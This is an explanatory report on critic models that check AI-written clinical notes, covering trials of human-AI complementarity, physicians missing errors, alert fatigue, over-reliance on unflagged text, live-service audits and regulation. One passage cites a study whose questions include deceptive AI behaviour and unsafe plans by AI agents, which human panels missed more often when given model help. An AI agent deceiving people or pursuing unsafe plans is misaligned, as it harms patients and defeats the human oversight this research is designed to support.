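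### What later trials changed

Later experiments tested what kind of help reviewers should see. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a model that searched the web and judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. On 1,918 sentences, the model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of raters.

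The raters' majority vote was still more accurate than the model on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident (71.3% against 60.5%). Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the model's output. On the uncertain sentences, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help. Those who saw search results and quoted evidence, but no verdict or explanation from the model, were right 73.3% of the time. The other kinds of help brought no statistically significant improvement.

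Showing raters only the evidence worked best because it did not mislead them when the model was wrong. When the model was right, the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the model was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 85% when the model was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when the model was wrong.

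This suggests that a clinical checker should show the ward note's order for 2.5 mg next to the draft's 5 mg before showing its assessment. But even a highlight without comment implies that the draft may be wrong, because the doctor knows that the checker flags only suspected errors.

The combined accuracy of people and model rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when the raters were given evidence. Some of this increase may reflect practice, because the raters with evidence worked later and some had taken part before. In a further round, experienced raters working without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. Evidence no longer helped them significantly, and seeing the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A hospital that tests a checker only during the first weeks of use could therefore get a misleading result.

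Results from other tasks suggest that the benefits of combining people and models are hard to achieve. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and model judgements improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the model alone. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of items, so even a perfect method of choosing between them could have improved accuracy by at most 8.9 points.

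In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave panels of three people and AI models 3,957 questions on topics such as factual claims, deceptive AI behaviour and unsafe plans by AI agents. Without help, the panels were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Picking the right answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0% accuracy. But the researchers' practical methods for choosing between the two averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better one alone, because they could not reliably predict which would be right.

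Errors made by a human panel and a model were also less correlated (0.41) than errors made by Sonnet and Gemini (0.60). A clinician may therefore catch errors that a second model would miss, but only if the clinician still forms an independent judgement.

### Physicians reviewing drafts without a critic

Physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages miss many errors that a critic might catch. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with a draft reply. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. On average, the physicians failed to correct two-thirds of the flawed drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one physician corrected all four.

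Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that, for each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address it. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

Four errors are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely, and the physicians were in a simulation. More than one draft in five contained an error, much more than a doctor might expect in practice. Physicians might read less carefully if errors were rarer, but a doctor who had just seen the patient might notice a wrong detail more easily.

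Biro and colleagues did not test whether flags would have helped. The *CARE* trial compared reviews with and without highlights and found no clear change in the errors that clinicians corrected themselves. But it included only three clinicians, so it could easily have missed a useful benefit or a harmful drop in attention.

A larger trial should measure detection, time, and how often clinicians make a correct statement wrong because of a false flag, as the writer model sometimes did in the cardiology study. Clinicians may be better than the model at rejecting false flags, but counting only the errors they catch would not show this.

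### AI Consult in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, has tested a checker with clinicians on a much larger scale. Its tool, AI Consult, checks clinicians' own documentation and decisions, including diagnoses and treatments, rather than text written by a model. The results are useful evidence of how clinicians respond to flags, but they do not show how well clinicians correct errors in model-written text.

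AI Consult runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. GPT-4o reads the entries and returns one of three colours. Green means no concern, and yellow is a warning that the clinician can choose to open. Red is a pop-up that clinicians must acknowledge before continuing, but they still make every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to an AI decision support tool. For the others, the tool recorded what it would have shown without displaying it. Physicians then rated 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

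Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the main study period. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. When errors are this common, even an imprecise checker will flag many real ones. Errors are much rarer in model-written notes, so a larger share of a similar checker's flags would be wrong.

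OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters did not know about the tool, which limits the risk of bias, but they often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their chance-corrected agreement on treatment errors was only 0.22.

A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured the effect of AI Consult on patients. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 Penda clinicians. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result slightly favoured AI Consult but was compatible with no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

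Expert reviewers judged the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans to be better in the AI Consult group. These improvements may not have led to better health, or the benefit may have been too small to detect because treatment rarely failed in either group. A study of checkers for model-written notes could also have trouble detecting a benefit, since most errors in notes will not harm a patient within two weeks.

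### Why clinicians ignore flags

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after seeing many unhelpful ones. During testing, early versions of Penda's AI Consult raised red alerts for missing details of patients' histories that clinicians in these clinics did not normally record. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert could trigger a new check on an unfinished section, which then raised another. The developers expected clinicians to start ignoring the alerts, so they relaxed the threshold for missing history and changed the triggers.

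That experience is a reason for caution, but it is not a controlled test of how many false flags clinicians will tolerate. Clinicians also ignored good alerts. Penda's reviewers considered most of the red alerts to be of high quality, yet at the start of the rollout, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as among clinicians who could not see the alerts.

Some of the reasons were unrelated to accuracy. The tool was slow when many clinicians used it at once, and some clinicians entered prescriptions only after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians to document during the visit and showed them how often they resolved alerts compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

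Clinicians with AI Consult made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it in the first month, a difference that could be chance, and 12.7% fewer in the main period. By then the developers had improved both the software and the coaching, so Korom and colleagues can't say how much each contributed. Clinicians with the most unresolved alerts had also begun to do worse again by the end of the study.

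In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 responses unjustified. At least 521 of those 716 were cases in which clinicians did not fully follow the advice, since they followed it fully in only 195 cases.

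A low false-alarm rate is not enough to make clinicians act on flags. Timing also matters for a note checker, because a doctor who sees a flag after signing the note has to reopen work they considered finished.

### Less careful reading of unflagged text

A reviewer may also rely on the critic too much and take the absence of a flag as a sign that the text is correct. Suppose the critic flags a share d of the errors, the reviewer corrects a share a of those flagged, and the reviewer finds a share u of the rest. Together they correct

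da + (1 − d)u

of the errors, and both miss (1 − d)(1 − u). The critic improves the review only if the first figure exceeds what the reviewer would correct alone.

In this example, a doctor working alone corrects one-third of errors, roughly the rate in the study of patient messages. The critic flags 40 of every 100 errors, and the doctor corrects 90% of these when paying attention to flags:

| | Flagged errors corrected (of 40) | Unflagged errors corrected (of 60) | Total corrected | Missed by both |
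|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | – | – | 33 | – |
| Critic, doctor still reads carefully | 36 | 20 | 56 | 40 |
| Critic, doctor ignores half of the correct flags | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Critic, doctor finds half as many unflagged errors | 36 | 10 | 46 | 50 |
| Critic, both problems | 20 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

When the doctor reads less carefully, the joint miss rate rises from 40% to 50%, even though the critic has not changed. The doctor still corrects more errors than when working alone, but loses almost half of the critic's benefit. With both problems, the doctor does worse than with no critic.

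With a weaker critic, a smaller drop in the doctor's attention would cancel the benefit. If the critic flagged only 25 of the 100 errors, close to the fact-by-fact checker's detection rate for planted omissions, and the doctor found half as many of the rest, the total would be 35, barely more than the 33 the doctor would correct alone. The example assumes that the doctor and critic miss errors independently. If they tend to find the same errors difficult, the joint-miss formula gives a higher starting rate of joint misses.

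The study by Shi and colleagues provides evidence that help can make people and models miss more of the same errors. Some panels saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation. Others worked through smaller questions that Gemini had mostly answered in advance. The table compares their accuracy with that of panels working without help:

| | Three answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
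|---|---|---|
| Panels right, all questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Panels right when the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Panel and model both wrong, share of all questions | 22% → 28% | 23% → 29% |

The figures in the last row follow from the published accuracies. Panels were more accurate overall with Gemini's help, but the share of questions that both the panel and Gemini got wrong rose by about five percentage points. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would miss this increase.

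The task closest to a checker's work was recognising dangerous actions that an AI agent intended to take. Panels missed 10.3% of the unsafe plans without help, 18.8% with Sonnet's answers and 15.1% with Gemini's help, although they recognised safe plans better with help. Offering several answers also gave them little protection. On two of the datasets, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its answers was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time.

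These comparisons do not prove that the help caused every change, and the participants were online workers, not clinicians. The model answers used for scoring were separate from the help people saw, and on two datasets the scored model could search the web while the assistant could not. More importantly, people saw suggested answers instead of flags. The results show that people can adopt a model's mistakes, but they do not directly measure how carefully a doctor reads a note with no flags.

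Penda's data could provide a more direct test of whether a green mark makes clinicians careless. Physicians found treatment errors in 33.6% of visits for which AI Consult's final verdict on treatment was green, so a green mark does not guarantee good care, but this figure does not establish that the mark contributed to the errors. The software also ran invisibly for the comparison group, so researchers could take visits whose first verdict was green and compare later errors between clinicians who saw the mark and those who did not.

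Researchers could take model-written notes, plant errors that the critic is known to miss, and compare how often clinicians find those errors with and without the critic's flags elsewhere in the note. If clinicians found fewer of them with the flags, that would show that the critic had reduced their attention to unflagged text.

Hospitals could also delay the flags until the doctor has read and corrected the draft. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on a model's mistakes if they must decide for themselves before seeing its advice. Delaying the flags would preserve the doctor's independent reading, but it would add a second review to a process that hospitals adopted partly to save time.

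## Checkers in live clinical services

In a trial, researchers know where the errors are, so they can count the ones that both the checker and the clinician miss. A live service has no list of known errors. It can still use a checker in four ways: to rewrite drafts before anyone sees them, to show flags to the clinician, to monitor a sample of finished text, or to compare products before buying one. Most published figures from live services are counts of what the checker flagged, not what it missed.

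### Rewriting the draft before anyone sees it

Abridge's August 2025 whitepaper, *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, describes a checker built into the company's ambient scribe. A model trained on more than 50,000 examples judges how well the source supports each claim in the first draft and writes out its reasoning. A second system then corrects the claim, deletes it or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. In the company's example, a patient says "Prozac" and then corrects it to "Lexapro", and the system replaces the wrong name in the draft.

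The checker caught 97% of unsupported claims, and GPT-4o caught 82%, on an internal benchmark of more than 10,000 encounters that included claims altered to make them unsupported. The whitepaper gives no false-alarm rate and no results from live notes. At the sentence error rate that Asgari and colleagues found, 22% of the checker's flags would be correct if its false-alarm rate were 5%, and 59% if it were 1%. Any false flag that the second system fails to dismiss could lead to a correct statement being changed or deleted.

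Tortus tested a similar checker, the Shell, on live data as part of AI Airlock, a programme in which the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works with companies on unresolved questions about medical AI. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the Shell was consistently effective at removing hallucinated content, both offline and in a shadow run, where software processes real cases alongside the normal service.

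Tortus' Shell achieved a precision of 0.989 in live use. If that is the share of removals that were justified, about one removal in 90 took out something correct. Precision does not measure how many hallucinations the Shell left in. Tortus reports that about a third of live notes were free of hallucinations before correction, so the Shell may be changing about two notes in three. The clinician still reviews the result but cannot easily notice a wrongly deleted sentence unless the software displays what it removed.

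### Flags shown to the clinician

Penda Health's AI Consult is the best-measured checker in a live clinical service, but it checks clinicians' own entries rather than model output. The closest evidence for model-written text comes from the small *CARE* trial, which did not take place in a live service.

Abridge's Linked Evidence tool shows clinicians the evidence behind each part of a note. It does not flag passages that may be wrong, so clinicians have to decide what to check.

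Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, ran critic models on 1,446 notes from the live service of Suki, the scribe company where they work. The critics flagged at least one hallucination in 86% of the notes and at least one omission in 97%. At these rates, a single warning for the whole note would be of little use because nearly every note would trigger it.

### Monitoring a sample

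Stanford Medicine uses a checker to monitor ChatEHR, a chat tool that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) examined 10% of the conversations from 9 September to 1 December 2025. The sample contained 719 summaries, which are answers to clinicians' requests rather than signed notes. The checker found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 1.60 contradicted the record and 0.73 had no basis in it. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim.

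The Stanford team adapted its checker from VeriFact. The checker cuts each summary into overlapping 500-character passages and retrieves up to 200 similar pieces of the record for each passage. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks whether the record supports every clinically relevant fact in the passage. A second prompt sorts the problems by type and grades the worst harm the summary could cause, from none to death.

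VeriFact's agreement with clinicians does not carry over to this version, which uses a different model and does not split the text into claims. It cuts the text into overlapping pieces instead, so a drug can be separated from its dose, and an error in an overlap may be counted twice. The model also has to explain everything wrong with a piece in one or two sentences, so it may leave some errors out.

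In the pilot, a manual review found that the errors were mostly events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions attributed to the wrong person and mistaken inferences about care plans. At the sampled rate, all the summaries from those 12 weeks would produce about 16,600 flags. Reviewing them all would take about 670 hours at the pace of the clinicians who labelled statements for VeriFact, and reviewing only the flags in the sample would take about 68 hours.

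User feedback is a poor substitute for that review. Only about 5% of ChatEHR users gave feedback, and 72.6% of the ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive.

In Suki's data, automated flags also matched clinicians' complaints only loosely. Notes with fewer flagged problems received slightly better ratings (correlation −0.15). When a clinician complained about a particular kind of error, the critic for that error usually reported no more of it than in other notes. The critics for text in the wrong section had found between 54% and 100% of planted examples, depending on the type, but they found only 13% of the misplaced text that clinicians had marked themselves, with a precision of 24%. A hospital that relied on such critics could see its flag rate fall while the problems its clinicians complain about remained.

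### The summary tool at Mount Sinai

An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues evaluated a tool that summarises patients' notes inside the electronic record at Mount Sinai, a seven-hospital health system in New York. The tool comes from Epic, which supplies the record software. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters.

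An automated detector found the errors by splitting each summary into small units of content and checking each unit separately. The researchers developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five more, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 units. They then ran it on the other 671 summaries, and it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

The 11.79% is therefore the share of units the detector flagged, and physicians did not confirm each flagged error. The validation also leaves more doubt than a reader might infer from the 96.95% figure. The detector and the physicians disagreed on nine units in the five summaries. If the detector flagged units there at the same 11.79% rate, it flagged about 35. In that case, about 74% of its flags were right if all nine disagreements were false alarms, and it caught about 80% of the errors if all nine were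 missed errors. Five summaries are also too few to represent seven hospitals.

On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the available notes, and the detector's figure does not cover important facts in the unused notes. The 5.8% is not a measure of omissions, because hospital notes repeat one another and many may be irrelevant to a summary.

Only 37.9% of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries matched in meaning. A hospital that wants to investigate an error has to store the summary the clinician read, because generating it again may produce a different one.

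### Omissions mistaken for unsupported claims

Monitoring also requires a checker to classify errors correctly. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, published in 2025, describes a test by Philips of a critic model on radiology impressions, the short conclusions that summarise a report's written findings. The critic scored each impression from 0 to 10 on four qualities. Two radiologists then stated whether they agreed with its scores for 70 impressions, which gave 140 judgements per quality:

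| Quality | Radiologists agreed with the critic |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 117 (84%) |
| Groundedness (based on the findings) | 109 (78%) |
| Accuracy | 105 (75%) |
| Completeness | 91 (65%) |

The critic tended to lower the groundedness score when an impression left something out. The radiologists counted omissions against completeness and judged groundedness only by whether the content came from the report. Philips had used the same system prompt for all four qualities, which may have contributed to the confusion. A hospital with such a critic could see a rise in "unsupported" content and try to stop its writer model from inventing facts when the model was actually omitting them.

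The critic also gave higher scores to impressions with recommendations, even inappropriate ones such as advice to operate, which the radiologists considered outside a radiologist's usual role. The radiologists' scores were not a firm standard, because they showed only fair agreement with each other.

### Choosing between products

Oxford University Hospitals compared four scribes in inpatient and outpatient services from July to November 2025. The four were Accurx Scribe, Tortus, Heidi and Lyrebird, according to HTN's *Oxford University Hospitals shares evaluation of ambient voice pilots*. In Oxford University Hospitals' *Successful AVT pilot at OUH shows promising results for staff and patients* (2026), nearly 90% of clinicians reported spending less time on documentation, and 73% reported better wellbeing. Almost 70% of participants rated the dictation quality good or excellent.

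In its statement, the trust describes the notes as consistently accurate, with "only minor edits needed". It gives no error rate for any of the four products and does not mention a checker. Clinicians may have made few edits because the notes contained few errors or because they missed errors, as most physicians did in the study of draft patient messages.

Critic models can provide the missing comparison, as they did in the audit of three scribes by Fox and colleagues. But the results may become outdated. The researchers had no version number for any of the products, and 121 of the 565 notes came from June 2026, while most of the others came from August. A buyer therefore cannot tell whether the product on sale is the version they tested, and would need to repeat the comparison after major updates.

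### Rules in the UK, the US and the EU

NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* confirms that scribes are not medical devices under current UK rules if they are intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes "for review by a clinician". A built-in checker does not replace that review. Products intended to support diagnosis or treatment are medical devices, so a checker that compares a note with its transcript is more likely to be exempt than one that looks for errors in the treatment.

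Checks on a writer model can also help keep a scribe within its exemption. In the Tortus test, about 39% of live notes contained content beyond the product's intended purpose with its safeguards off, and 20% did with them on. It is unclear which safeguard caused the reduction, because the one designed to resist manipulation had no significant effect in live use. The MHRA has no authority over products that are not medical devices, so it does not assess the checkers built into them.

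The signing clinician remains responsible for the note. The General Medical Council's *Good medical practice* requires UK doctors to make sure their records are clear and accurate. MHRA warns in an Airlock report that clinicians may review less carefully as they come to trust a product, so human review may become a less reliable safeguard. MHRA does not treat its Airlock reports as formal guidance.

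In the US, Medicare's conditions of participation require the person responsible for a hospital service to authenticate its entry in the patient's record, with no exception for model-written text. Federal device law exempts some decision-support software if, among other conditions, it lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. A checker that comments on treatment would therefore have a stronger case for exemption if it showed the evidence behind each flag.

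The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. Medical software that needs outside assessment counts as high-risk, but these duties do not yet apply to it. National law determines who is responsible for a signed note. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so the maker of a defective checker could also face claims. None of these UK, US or EU provisions requires a service to use a checker or sets a minimum detection rate.

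### Auditing unflagged notes

If staff review only flagged notes, they can measure a checker's precision but not its detection rate. Clinicians' own reports have the same limitation. Epocrates describes a 10-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital physicians received model-written summaries. The safety results came from the physicians' reports, so they could not include errors that no physician noticed.

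The remedy is to draw a random sample of unflagged notes and have clinicians compare each one with its source. Suppose a checker examines 10,000 notes a month and flags 2,000, and reviewers confirm an error in 1,000 of those. Its precision is 50%. The hospital then audits 200 of the 8,000 unflagged notes:

| Audited notes with an error | Estimated unflagged notes with an error | Estimated detection rate (95% confidence interval) |
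|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 | 86% (71% to 94%) |
| 12 | 480 | 68% (55% to 78%) |
| 40 | 1,600 | 38% (32% to 45%) |

Without the audit, these three checkers would look identical. To estimate how many serious errors a checker misses, the hospital would need a larger sample, because serious errors are rarer.

The auditors should not know which notes the checker flagged, so the sample should mix flagged and unflagged notes. Auditors will also miss errors. In a study by Gupta and colleagues, three clinicians divided up 40 reference notes from ACI-Bench and marked 44 sentences as hallucinations. The total rose to 102 after a clinician ruled on every disagreement with the critic models. That clinician could see the critics' verdicts, which may have inflated the total, but the increase is still a good reason to have two people read each note independently.

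Repeated tests on fixed examples can supplement these audits. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends regularly running a checker on cases with known answers and raising an alert if its results differ from the baseline by more than 5%. These tests can reveal that an update has changed the checker, but not that clinicians have started using the writer model for a kind of note the examples do not cover.

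If the checker rewrites drafts, the hospital also needs to keep each original draft. Auditors can then compare both versions with the source and count the correct statements that the checker removed or made wrong.
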